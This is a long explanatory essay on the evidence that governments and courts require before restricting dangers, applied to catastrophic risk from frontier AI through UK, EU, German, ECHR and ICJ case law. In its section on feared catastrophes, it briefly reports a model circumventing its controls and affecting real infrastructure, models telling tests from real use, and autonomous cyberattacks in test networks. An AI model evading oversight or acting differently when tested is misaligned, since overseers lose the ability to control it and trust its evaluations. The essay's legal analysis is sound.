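# Legal evidence thresholds for security threats and catastrophic AI risk

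## What must a government show before it restricts something as dangerous?

In most legal systems, officials need evidence before they close a road, recall food, deport someone or refuse an export licence. The evidentiary threshold is how much evidence they need and of what kind, and it differs a good deal between branches of law. The EU's public-security test requires a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The precautionary principle allows a state to act before scientists have proved the risk. Courts that review a measure for proportionality consider the danger and also whether the measure suits its aim, goes no further than necessary and avoids an excessive burden.

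Lawmakers and judges developed many of these thresholds for familiar dangers such as offenders, diseases and faulty products. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a harder case. Some researchers fear that it could lead to catastrophe, with mass death or comparable damage to society. Others find that implausible, and most of the feared harm has not happened yet. A few legal concepts help explain the difficulty, and a bridge can serve as an example for all of them.

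### An unsafe bridge

Suppose a city engineer finds corrosion in the leg of an old steel bridge and thinks the bridge may fail. The city closes it. A trucking company that now faces a long detour asks a court to reopen it.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. Suppose a city has closed a company's bridge and the inspection is inconclusive. If the city has to prove the bridge is unsafe, the bridge reopens, whereas the same evidence would keep it shut if the company had to prove it safe. Usually whoever brings a claim must prove it, but a statute can put the burden elsewhere, for instance by requiring an owner to show that a bridge is safe before it opens.

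The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Civil courts mostly require only that a claim be more likely true than not, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The proposition to be proved often matters more than the standard. If the engineer puts the chance of collapse this year at one in ten, the city cannot show that the bridge will probably fall this year. Under the same standard, it may have no trouble showing that the leg has probably lost a third of its thickness, or that a one-in-ten chance of collapse exists.

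Under the *Inspection procedures* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the owner must close a bridge when its gross live load capacity, roughly the weight of traffic it can carry, is less than three tons. Nobody has to prove that a collapse is coming. The drafters decided in advance that a bridge this weak is dangerous, so the official only has to calculate its capacity.

A trigger written in advance spares officials an argument about the future, but the measurement it depends on can be wrong. Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge fell about 100 feet into a park in January 2022 with six vehicles on or near it, injuring four people. According to the NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* (2024), inspectors had repeatedly recommended repairs, but the city had not acted on them. Contractors had also miscalculated the bridge's load rating, making errors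 about the metal lost from its legs, the legs' resistance to buckling and the amount of asphalt on the deck. A correct calculation would have required the city to close the bridge.

The standard of review is how closely the judge examines the city's decision. One judge might redo the city's load calculation from the beginning, while another might ask only whether a reasonable engineer could have reached the same answer. Deference is the weight the judge gives to the city's own judgment. A judge can examine a decision closely and still defer, for example by reading every page of the calculation but accepting the engineer's choice of buckling factor because the engineer knows more about buckling. Deference on technical judgment is separate from deference on the meaning of a statute. Since 2024, US federal courts have had to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, rather than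 defer to the agency that applies it.

A judge who upholds the closure under the lighter kind of review finds only that the city could reasonably think the bridge was dangerous, not that it actually was. People often miss this when they cite a court victory as proof that a threat was real.

### Proving a fact and assessing a risk

In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the UK Supreme Court explained how evidence of a future danger differs from evidence of a past event. The appellant had lived in territory held by the Islamic State group in Syria from 2014 to 2017, and the Home Secretary had stripped her of British citizenship as a risk to national security. The court rejected her lawyers' argument that the specialist tribunal hearing her appeal should make its own findings on the facts behind that assessment, including whether she had aligned herself with the group.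 "A risk is a possibility," Lord Reed wrote, and evidence too weak to prove a fact on the balance of probabilities can still establish a possibility.

Lord Reed borrowed an illustration from an earlier judge. In 1940 the people responsible for air-raid warnings receive five unconfirmed sightings of what may be enemy bombers. They cannot say of any one sighting that it is probably a bomber. But their task is to decide whether there is a risk of a raid, and for that purpose the relevant fact is that the reports came in. Some arithmetic helps here. If each sighting has a 10% chance of being real, and the sightings are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. That fails the civil standard and is plainly enough to sound the sirens. (At 20% each the figure is 67%, so the earlier judge went slightly too far in adding that nobody could logically combine unproven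 sightings into a finding that bombers were coming.)

The court was building on *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), a decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. The Home Secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani minister of religion over alleged support for militants abroad. The tribunal tested each allegation against "a high civil balance of probabilities", found none of them proved, and allowed the man's appeal. The Law Lords held that the tribunal had applied the wrong test, though they did not fully agree on the right one. Lord Slynn thought fairness still required the government to prove specific past acts to the civil standard, after which it needed to show only a "real possibility" of future harm. Lord Hoffmann thought the tribunal should consider whether the case as a whole supported the Home Secretary's view, rather than treat each reason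 like a count in an indictment. The Supreme Court has since followed Lord Hoffmann where the two differ. If these approaches were applied to AI, a government that relied on a model's escape from a test environment would have to prove the escape under Lord Slynn's, but could weigh an unconfirmed report with the other evidence under Lord Hoffmann's.

Neither case gives a government unlimited discretion. The UK Supreme Court added that an assessment of risk still needs some basis in objective evidence. Both cases also arose under immigration and nationality statutes that give a minister wide discretion, so a court might be stricter about a ban on a product. Lord Slynn accepted that the danger need not be direct or immediate, which is a much looser test than one that requires a "present" threat.

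The court gave two reasons for attaching "very considerable weight" to the minister's view. The institutional reason is that serving intelligence officers, unlike judges, know how reliable an informant has been. The constitutional reason is that voters can remove a government that misjudges public safety but cannot remove a tribunal.

### What the word "threat" runs together

Calling something a threat combines four judgments: whether the danger is real, how likely the harm is, how soon it would come, and how bad it would be. The danger is real if evidence supports a way for the harm to come about.

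The likelihood, severity and timing of a harm can vary independently. A corroded bridge may be certain to collapse in thirty years, or it may have a small chance of collapsing tonight. It may carry walkers over a stream or a motorway over a town. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of one person, but a test that requires probable harm would allow restriction only in the second case. Timing matters because a city with thirty years can repair the bridge while keeping it open, so closing it early is hard to defend unless the repair would take thirty years.

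Official risk rankings do not always separate the four. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, sorts AI risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency covers the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and the time left to intervene, while consequences cover reach, duration and reversibility. The scheme is sensible for its purpose of setting priorities, but it does not rank risks by likelihood, which a court would ask about almost at once.

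It is reasonable to require a government to show a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe, and the air-raid example depends on this. It is much harder to see how severity could make up for having no evidence that the danger exists, because anyone can describe a terrible outcome.

### Three feared catastrophes

Developers train general-purpose AI models on very large amounts of data, and the models can write, program, analyse data and operate other software. Which of them count as "frontier" changes as the technology improves. The World Internet Conference includes specialised models and the agents and robots built on them, and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. That approach suits a survey, but a regulator who has to say which company is in breach would rather have a fixed threshold like the three-ton rule.

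One fear is an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical systems such as power, hospitals or payments. Models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that criminals and state-associated groups were already using such models. According to the World Internet Conference, models have since carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defences. But tests that OpenAI published in July 2026 indicated that models could not yet complete a whole attack unaided against well-defended targets. The evidence of ordinary harm is strong, although it is unclear how far that harm would scale.

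The next concern is that a model could give a novice knowledge about biological weapons that only trained specialists now have. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as materials and laboratory work, would still hold a novice back. Being unable to rule out a danger is far from showing that it exists, and much of the legal argument is about that difference.

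The last is loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely difficult. Bengio and colleagues say this would require systems that can evade oversight and carry out long plans, that tend to use those abilities against people's intentions, and that are deployed with enough access to do damage. Using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that systems lacked the abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI described an incident in which a model circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it happened outside the laboratory, while most earlier evidence came from inside it.

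### Why these fit badly

Officials in a deportation case can examine the person's history, and bridge engineers can study inspection records and past collapses. No AI catastrophe of the kinds just described has happened, so nobody can estimate a rate from past cases. The evidence for catastrophic risks consists mainly of capability tests and expert judgment, as the World Internet Conference acknowledges. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

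Experts on loss of control also disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them, and no inspection would settle the disagreement today. Two engineers who disagree over a buckling factor, by contrast, can at least examine the same leg and use the same formula. How a court treats a split among experts depends heavily on what the government must show. An even split defeats the government if it must prove that the danger is more likely than not, but helps it if it need only show that its view was reasonable, because reasonable people evidently hold that view.

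In many fields it is right to wait for better evidence, but for some of these dangers the conclusive evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that do not work and delay can leave society exposed. The House of Lords accepted in 2001 that a state need not wait to act until someone has done harm. That reasoning needs a limit, because one can attach some possibility of disaster to almost any powerful technology. If a bare possibility of a large enough disaster were sufficient, a government could justify restricting almost all of them.

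The case for judges deferring to the government rests partly on the government knowing things that they do not. With frontier AI, developers hold much of the important information and have commercial reasons to keep it to themselves. An agency that has tested a model itself therefore has a better claim to deference than one that relies on news reports.

### Who is asking, and for what

Disputes over how much evidence "the law" requires for AI often mix up three situations.

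A legislature that passes a general law regulates a whole class of activity, so it can act on trends, forecasts and expert reviews without proving anything about a particular firm. If someone challenges the law, judges measure it against a constitution, a treaty or a human-rights statute, and how closely they examine it depends largely on the right at stake. In a 2004 terrorism case on which the UK Supreme Court relied, Lord Bingham gave great weight to the view of ministers and Parliament because predicting what people might do, and when, was "a pre-eminently political judgment". The three-ton rule is also general, although it is a regulation and not an act of Congress.

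An authority that acts against one company needs a legal power that covers the case and information about that company or its product. Evidence that frontier models in general are dangerous does not show that one developer's model is dangerous, let alone that it is more dangerous than a rival's model that the authority has not restricted. The company will normally have a right to respond, though perhaps only after the authority has acted. The woman in the citizenship case, for example, could put her side only on appeal.

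A private party who asks a court for an order has no statutory discretion and doesn't answer to voters, so the reasons for deferring to a government don't apply, and the judge becomes the primary decision-maker. The claimant carries the burden of proof and usually has to show that this defendant's conduct threatens a harm to the claimant that the law recognises. Even if both rely on the same engineer's report, a city that closes the corroded bridge has to satisfy the court that closing it was a reasonable response to the report, whereas a resident who lives under the bridge and wants it closed has to persuade the judge that the report is right.

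## What counts as a genuine, present and serious threat in EU law?

An EU government that expels a foreigner or blocks an import must comply with EU law as well as its own. The EU treaties guarantee that people, goods, services and capital can move between member states, with exceptions for public policy and public security. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, reads those exceptions narrowly, because a government could otherwise escape the treaties whenever it wished by deciding alone what counts as a security matter. The public-security test comes from that narrow reading.

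The early cases concerned individual foreign workers. In *Bonsignore*, decided in 1975, German authorities wanted to expel an Italian over a firearms offence. An Advocate General, who gives the CJEU non-binding opinions, recorded the authorities' main argument that gun crime by foreigners had risen sharply and immediate expulsions would counter a further rise. The Court held that a state may not expel one person to deter others. Later that year, in *Rutili*, it required the individual's own conduct to pose a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat".

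The word "present" comes from the CJEU's *Régina v Pierre Bouchereau* (1977). A London magistrates' court was considering whether to recommend deporting a Frenchman who had been guilty of drug possession twice within six months. The CJEU held that earlier convictions matter only as evidence of personal conduct that amounts to a "present threat". Separately, it held that a state can rely on public policy only where there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, beyond the disturbance that any crime causes.

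Article 27(2) of Directive 2004/38, which governs the free movement of EU citizens and their families, combined the two answers into one test, a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. It also bars reasons that are detached from the particular case or rely on "general prevention". In cases about goods, services and capital, however, the Court usually leaves out the word "present". That gives governments some room to argue about a product's future dangers, though a case about a Hungarian quarry suggests the room is small.

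### What each word adds

A threat is *genuine* if there is evidence for it in the case at hand. This requirement also makes it harder for governments to use security as a pretext, and the directive separately forbids them from invoking security for economic ends.

*Present*, when the threat is a person, usually means that he or she has a tendency today to repeat the dangerous conduct.

A threat must be more serious to count as *sufficiently serious* when the person has more to lose. Under the directive, a state needs "serious grounds" to expel a permanent resident, and "imperative grounds of public security" to expel one who has lived there for ten years. *Securing the EU Public Order* (2013) argues that the expulsion cases depend on both the seriousness of the threat and the person's integration into the country. The same evidence may therefore justify expelling a newcomer but not a long-settled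 resident.

Public security is a *fundamental interest of society*, and the CJEU's *K. v Staatssecretaris van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2018) interprets it broadly to include direct threats to the population's "peace of mind and physical security" and the risk of a serious disturbance to foreign relations. An engineered pandemic or a cyberattack that shut down hospitals would plainly qualify. A government worried about frontier AI could therefore easily name the interest at stake, but would have much more difficulty showing that the threat to it is genuine and present.

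### Proving the threat against a person

The 2018 judgment concerned two men, K. and H.F. The Netherlands had refused both men refugee status because there were serious reasons to believe that they had committed war crimes or crimes against humanity, though no court had convicted either of them. K. had served in a Bosnian army unit from 1992 until he deserted in 1994, and had lived in the Netherlands since 2001. H.F., an Afghan, wanted to live in Belgium as the father of a Dutch citizen. Dutch and Belgian officials reasoned that crimes of that gravity make a person a permanent threat, so they did not need to assess what he might do in the future.

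The CJEU has held that a past decision to exclude someone from refugee status cannot by itself prove that he is a current threat. States exclude people because they do not deserve refugee status, whether or not they are still dangerous. Officials must therefore assess the individual, considering how grave the alleged acts were, what part he played in them, whether he acted under duress, how long ago they took place and how he has behaved since.

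The Court then softened the requirement. It held that past conduct alone may be enough, and that if the acts were exceptionally grave, the threat may persist even after many years. A man whose conduct shows a lasting "disposition hostile to the fundamental values" of the EU can be a present threat even if his crimes are very unlikely to happen again outside the war that produced them. Severity partly replaces likelihood in this test, and it is not obvious what evidence an official would need to prove such a disposition, or what evidence the man could use to disprove it. The closest counterpart in AI would be a model that shows a dangerous tendency in tests but has had no opportunity to act on it.

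After finding a threat, the state must still consider whether a milder measure would protect the public equally well, and weigh the danger against the person's family life and right to free movement.

The judgment does not settle who must prove such a threat, or to what standard. The UK Upper Tribunal's *Antonio Troitino Arranz v Secretary Of State for the Home Department* (2017), decided while EU law still applied there, is unusually explicit on both points. Arranz had belonged to ETA, the Basque separatist group, and had served 24 years in a Spanish prison for a 1986 attack that killed 12 civil guards and injured 60 other people. After his release in 2011, he travelled to London on forged identity papers and shared a house with another man whom Spain suspected of ETA links. The Home Secretary decided to deport him as a present threat. A lower tribunal agreed, but it put the burden of proof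 on Arranz and held it against him that he had not testified to any regret.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It reasoned that a state restricting a right under the directive is relying on an exception, so the state must prove on the balance of probabilities that the exception applies. The tribunal also decided for itself whether Arranz was a threat, instead of asking whether the Home Secretary could reasonably think so. In the citizenship case of U3, by contrast, the UK Supreme Court gave great weight to the minister's assessment. Both cases involved terrorism and the same government department. The approaches differed mainly because U3 involved no EU right for the minister to override.

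Much of the evidence that defeated the Home Secretary concerned people other than Arranz. One expert testified that ETA was defunct and that there was no sign of any member returning to violence since its permanent ceasefire in 2011. Andrew Silke, an academic expert on terrorism who had never interviewed Arranz, put the reoffending rate for most convicted terrorists below 10%. The government called no expert to contradict them. It suggested that Arranz might use his "knowledge and potential access to weapons" to commit crimes, which the tribunal dismissed as "bare assertion and mere speculation". Statistics about a group can evidently help to show that a member is not dangerous, even though a state may not infer that someone is dangerous from membership alone.

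The tribunal saw no reason to expect reoffending, so it did not have to say how likely reoffending would need to be to meet the test. That question would matter for AI, where a government might be able to prove that there is a small chance of disaster, as with the corroded bridge, but not that disaster is probable.

The tribunal held that past conduct alone could never be enough, despite the Court's 1977 ruling, but that part of its decision has not lasted. In 2018 the English Court of Appeal treated the 1977 exception as still binding, though only for "very extreme" conduct, according to Immigration Barrister's *Deportation Protections for Long-Resident EU Nationals*.

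### From people to products and investments

Campus Oil (1984) shows what kind of evidence can justify a restriction on goods. Ireland depended almost entirely on imported oil, and it required importers to buy up to 35% of their petroleum products from a state-owned refinery at prices set by a minister. The Court accepted that an interruption of supply could endanger the country's institutions, its essential services and even the survival of its inhabitants. Supplies had not stopped when Ireland acted, but its dependence was documented and the oil crises of the 1970s had shown how a shortage comes about. The Court allowed the scheme only if the refinery could not sell its output at competitive prices, and only to the extent needed to keep the refinery available for a crisis.

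In *Association Eglise de scientologie de Paris* (2000), the CJEU extended the threat test to capital. Two Scientology organisations challenged a French law that required advance permission for any foreign investment that might represent a threat to public policy, public health or public security. The Court accepted that a government may sometimes need to approve investments beforehand, because money is difficult to identify and block once it has entered the country. But it ruled against France because the law did not define the threat any further, so investors could not tell when they needed permission. The Court did not decide whether Scientology endangered anyone.

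Both halves of that reasoning apply to AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall the copies, which is a good argument for checking models before release. But a national law that required permission for "dangerous models" without specifying which models it covered would probably fail for the same reason as the French law.

The CJEU relied very little on forecasts of harm in *Omega Spielhallen- und Automatenaufstellungs-GmbH v Oberbürgermeisterin der Bundesstadt Bonn* (2004). Police in Bonn had banned a laser game in which players pretended to kill each other. The ban restricted trade between member states because a British company supplied the equipment. The CJEU applied the threat test and upheld the ban. Germany did not have to show that the game made anyone violent, because the game itself offended against human dignity,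 which the German constitution protects. Other member states did not have to share the German view, according to the summary by Law and Pluralism. It helped that the ban covered only games in which people shot at human targets.

How much a state must predict therefore depends on the interest it invokes. A government that banned a use of AI as an affront to dignity could cite the use itself as evidence, whereas one that feared a catastrophe would have to show how it might come about.

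Most of the recent failed attempts to meet this test come from Hungary. Its government stopped Xella, a Hungarian maker of concrete products with a German parent and a Bermudan company further up the ownership chain, from buying a local quarry. The minister saw a "longer term risk" to the supply of gravel, sand and clay, especially in the surrounding region. The CJEU's press release *The objective of ensuring the supply of gravel, sand and clay* (2023) gives two reasons why this justification failed. Supplying builders with gravel is not a fundamental interest of society in the way that supplying petroleum, telecommunications or energy is, and the purchase was not capable of creating a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. The Court did not say that the risk was too distant, and the minister lost even though the formula omitted the word "present".

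An Advocate General had been more sympathetic, advising the CJEU that the supply of certain raw materials might justify restrictions in times of crisis. Hungary's next case raised a similar issue. During the pandemic, Hungary had required companies to notify the state before exporting construction materials and had given itself the right to buy the materials first. There was a worldwide scarcity at the time, but according to the CJEU's *Free Movement of Goods* (2025), Hungary did not establish that it amounted to a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. A state therefore needs evidence that a problem is grave enough to endanger society, as well as evidence that it exists.

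Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the CJEU in that case, identified more specific weaknesses. The decree covered exports but not sales within Hungary, which was inconsistent with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure from shortages. Szpunar was willing to consider Hungary's other stated aim, supporting housing construction, but Hungary argued it only in the abstract. A duty to report sales data would also have been less restrictive, with narrower measures held in reserve for an actual shortage. A state that banned a class of AI models without first trying to collect information from developers could expect the same objection.

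A state has to justify a restriction only after someone has shown that the restriction exists. In the CJEU's *European Commission v Hungary* (2026), the European Commission challenged two rules for quarries and cement makers. The first imposed a fee of 90% of the price above a state-set level. It fell on four of the sector's 340 companies, three of them foreign-owned, and the Court found it to be an unjustified restriction. The second required new mines to extract a minimum volume. The Commission lost on this rule because it made only a general claim that the rule hindered market entry, without specific evidence.

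### Where the test stops applying

The threat test applies when a member state relies on public policy or public security to restrict free movement. For rules that do not discriminate against foreigners, a state may instead rely on other "overriding reasons in the public interest", such as consumer protection. These reasons generally do not require a threat to society, although the rule must still be proportionate. A state cannot always avoid the test this way, because CJEU case law, as Szpunar summarised it, applies the test to security of supply as such. A state could probably justify a national rule against deceptive chatbots without meeting the test, but a national ban on models that might help attackers would probably have to meet it.

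In its data-retention cases, where it accepted threats that are "present or foreseeable", the Court held that a government cannot put a measure outside EU law merely by citing national security. Governments sometimes claim a complete exemption under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Litigation over Huawei's telecoms equipment has also raised the question of when national security measures fall outside EU law.

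The more important limit is that the test applies to member states, not to the EU's own legislation. A member state that blocks a product is departing from the common rules on free movement, and the test determines whether its reason is good enough. When the EU legislates, it is writing the common rules, so it does not have to prove a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. It still needs a power in the treaties and must respect fundamental rights and proportionality. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, rests chiefly on the power to harmonise national rules for the internal market.

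If France alone banned the sale of AI models above a certain level of capability on public security grounds, it would have to show that those models pose a present or imminent threat to society. Its evidence would have to withstand the kind of scrutiny applied in the Hungarian gravel case. The EU legislature could enact the same ban on the basis of forecasts and disputed expert opinion, provided that the ban was proportionate. Anyone who argues that EU law forbids restrictions on AI without proof of a present threat is usually applying a rule for national governments to the EU.

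EU legislation also narrows what national governments may do. Where the EU has fully harmonised a subject, a state can no longer rely on the treaty exceptions and must use the safeguards in the legislation. According to the preamble to the AI Act, member states may not restrict AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to.

The threat test can still apply, because the EU sometimes writes it into its own laws, as it did in Directive 2004/38. Only the EU may legislate on trade with non-EU countries, but a 2015 regulation lets member states restrict exports on grounds of public security, in words almost identical to the treaty exception for goods. Hungary relied on that provision to defend its restrictions on exporting construction materials. The CJEU rejected the argument for the same reason as before, that Hungary had not shown a serious enough threat.

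### Is a ban on a class of AI models "general prevention"?

Opponents of the imaginary French ban could also invoke Article 27(2), which rules out general prevention. A European Commission communication on the directive's predecessor described general prevention as treating everyone in a group as a threat "without any individual assessment". A ban on all models above a threshold would treat models the same way, even though some would be harmless and some would have careful developers.

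The difficulty is that the rule was written for individuals. Article 27 protects EU citizens and their families, and it rules out general prevention as a justification because the threat must lie in the person's own conduct. In *Bonsignore*, it would have been unjust to deport one man because of what other foreigners might do. A careful developer may feel that it is likewise being restricted because of careless ones, but product rules routinely do this. For example, a rule that closes every bridge below a certain strength also closes some that would have stood for years.

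The trade cases support the same conclusion, because the judges did not look for dangerous personal conduct in any of them. Ireland's purchase rule covered every oil importer, and Bonn's order covered a type of game, whoever played it. In the Scientology case, the CJEU accepted in principle that a state might require permission for a whole category of investments.

A weaker form of the objection, that the ban may cover models that don't pose the danger, is sound. The Commission complained, among other things, that the Hungarian export decree covered materials for which nobody had identified a risk of shortage, as Szpunar reported to the CJEU. If only a few models above the French threshold could help someone build a weapon, France would have to explain why it had banned the rest. A threshold that measured the dangerous ability directly would be easier to defend than one based on model size.

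The bar on using general prevention as a justification would apply in full to measures against people. If a member state refused entry to a Danish engineer because she worked for a company whose models it considered dangerous, it would have to show that her own conduct was a present threat. Evidence about the company's models, or about AI researchers in general, would not be enough.

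## Can a future danger count as present or imminent?

Taken literally, the word "present" in the EU's public-security test would exclude most of what people fear from future AI. For national security, however, the CJEU accepted looser wording in *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020). The case concerned French and Belgian laws that required telecoms companies to keep records of when, where and with whom every customer communicated, in case the authorities later needed them. The court held that EU privacy law generally forbids such blanket retention, but it made an exception for a state that faces a serious threat to national security "shown to be genuine and present or foreseeable".

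The CJEU limited the exception to threats from activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism. A state may not order blanket retention to fight other crime, even serious crime. The government needs "sufficiently solid grounds" for believing that the threat exists, and a court or an independent body with binding powers must be able to check those grounds. Each order may last only as long as strictly necessary. The government may renew it if the threat persists, but retention must not become systematic.

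In France the word "foreseeable" has hardly mattered, because the government could point to attacks that had already happened. It ordered a year's data retention in *Décret no 2021-1363 du 20 octobre 2021* (2021) and again a year later. The telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile challenged the second order, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, dismissed the challenge in *N° 468361* (2023). The court listed eight attacks since 2020, ten foiled plots, a risk of espionage linked to the war in Ukraine, and recent foiled cyberattacks on financial and industrial systems. On that evidence it found the threat present as well as foreseeable. It also held that a renewal does not require a new or worse threat, so the time limit on each order does little to stop a government from retaining data year after year. A government that feared a first AI catastrophe would have no such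 list of past attacks and would have to rely on "foreseeable" alone.

### Early intervention in German police law

German police law traditionally requires a *specific danger*, meaning a particular situation that is sufficiently likely to cause harm in the foreseeable future if nobody intervenes. The Federal Constitutional Court (2016), reviewing the surveillance powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, accepted that legislators may let officers act earlier, while it is still unclear how the harm would come about. The officers must still have specific facts, not just general experience, indicating what type of incident might occur, that it will occur within a foreseeable time, and who is involved.

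The court relaxed these requirements for terrorism because attackers often plan far ahead and may have no criminal record. Police may watch someone without knowing what attack might come or when, if the person's own conduct makes it likely that they will commit one in the not so distant future. The court gave the example of someone who enters Germany after attending a terrorist training camp abroad. But it struck down a power to intercept the communications of people believed to be preparing terrorist crimes, because the vague wording allowed surveillance before any actual danger had arisen.

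A general threat does not meet the German threshold. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia searched databases for men who fitted the profile of a terrorist in hiding. Lower courts allowed the search, one of them on the "distant possibility" of harm. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) rejected that reasoning and required specific facts indicating that someone was planning or carrying out attacks, rather than a general threat such as the one since September 11. The CJEU was more permissive in 2020, when it held that a serious enough threat to the country can justify retaining, and even automatically analysing, the data of people with no apparent connection to the threat.

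Suppose German officials test an AI model and find it gives reliable instructions for producing a dangerous virus. They know the type of incident and the developer, but not which user might attempt an attack or when. They cannot rely on the training-camp exception, because it depends on a particular person's conduct. Police could probably watch a user who had asked for the instructions and then ordered laboratory equipment. The threshold is poorly suited to action against the model itself, because the court developed it for covert surveillance of people. It also does not bind a legislature that regulates products.

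### Emergencies under the European Convention

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In 1967 a group of colonels seized power in Greece, citing the danger of a communist takeover, and suspended many rights. In the *Greek case* (1969), the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, said that an emergency must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community, and be so exceptional that ordinary restrictions are plainly inadequate. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), the Commission examined the evidence and found no emergency that justified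 the colonels' actions.

The court read "imminent" broadly in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After September 11, the UK had suspended the right to liberty so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without charge when it could not deport them. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked on British soil, and the detainees argued that an "inchoate fear" of an attack was not enough. The court disagreed because the government had produced evidence of planned attacks, one of which might come without warning at any time, and a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike". The judges relied mainly on what the government knew when it acted, but added that the London bombings of July 2005 had shown the danger to be very real.

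British judges had also accepted that there was an emergency, by eight to one in the House of Lords, though two of the eight had considerable hesitation. The dissenter, Lord Hoffmann, thought that even deadly terrorism did not threaten the nation's life unless it endangered its institutions or its existence as a civil community. The European court did not require a danger to either. Although the courts accepted the emergency, the detainees won because the government was locking up only foreigners when British citizens posed the same threat.

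Governments have a wide margin of judgment under Article 15, but they must offer evidence. In 2021 Armenia failed to show that post-election demonstrations in its capital threatened the life of the nation, despite their scale and the violence they might have involved.

### A real and immediate risk to life

A state can also breach the Convention by doing too little. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot and wounded the boy and killed his father, and the family blamed the police for ignoring warnings. The European Court of Human Rights held that authorities violate the right to life if they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The family lost because the court found no point at which the police should have known that their lives were at such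 risk.

British judges treat a risk to life as "immediate" if it is present and continuing, and they do not require death to be likely. In *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012), a hospital let a suicidal patient go home on two days' leave, and she killed herself. An expert put the risk at about 5% on the day she left, rising to 20% two days later. The UK Supreme Court found that this risk was real and immediate.

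The duty extends to industrial hazards. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip near Istanbul that killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger of such an explosion nearly two years earlier, and the European court found that the residents had faced a real and immediate risk. On that approach, a hazard can be immediate long before anyone knows when the accident will happen. But the Turkish authorities had an inspection of an existing site that identified both how the accident could happen and who was at risk. A government worried about loss of control over AI mostly lacks that kind of evidence.

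*Osman* and later cases set out when a state must act. A state may often act much earlier, so a restriction on AI could be lawful even if the danger it addresses does not meet this test.

### A peril that is distant but certain

The clearest judicial statement that a distant danger can be imminent comes from a dispute about dams. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams and a power plant on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped its share of the work because it feared damage to drinking water, groundwater and wildlife. It pleaded *necessity*, which excuses a state for breaking an international obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril".

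In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest but rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It held that imminence means immediacy or proximity and goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". It added that a long-term peril might count as imminent once a state establishes that it is "certain and inevitable", however far off. A bridge that is certain to collapse in thirty years could therefore be an imminent peril today.

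Hungary's fears did not qualify as an imminent peril. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo plant was completed. Hungary could therefore get the proof it needed only by finishing the project it feared, which closely resembles the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI. The court made no allowance for this. Both countries had filed extensive scientific material, but the judges found it unnecessary to decide whose was better, because Hungary had not established a sufficiently certain peril and had other ways to respond. For instance, it could have discharged gravel into the river to protect the bed, or purified river water to supply Budapest, though purification would have cost more.

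The more distant a danger is, the more time there is to find another way of dealing with it. A distant danger will therefore rarely be both certain and avoidable only by breaking the obligation, unless some early step makes the harm impossible to prevent later.

### From clear and present danger to imminent lawless action

American courts tried a different approach, in which a severe enough harm could make up for doubts about its probability and timing. They later largely abandoned it. These cases were about punishing speech, not banning products.

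In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two Socialist Party officials over leaflets opposing conscription, which the party had sent to men drafted for the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes asked whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of harms that Congress may prevent, and called this "a question of proximity and degree". In a 1927 opinion, Justice Louis Brandeis explained why proximity should matter. He argued that a danger from speech is not clear and present if there is still time for full discussion, because people can answer a harmful argument with a better one.

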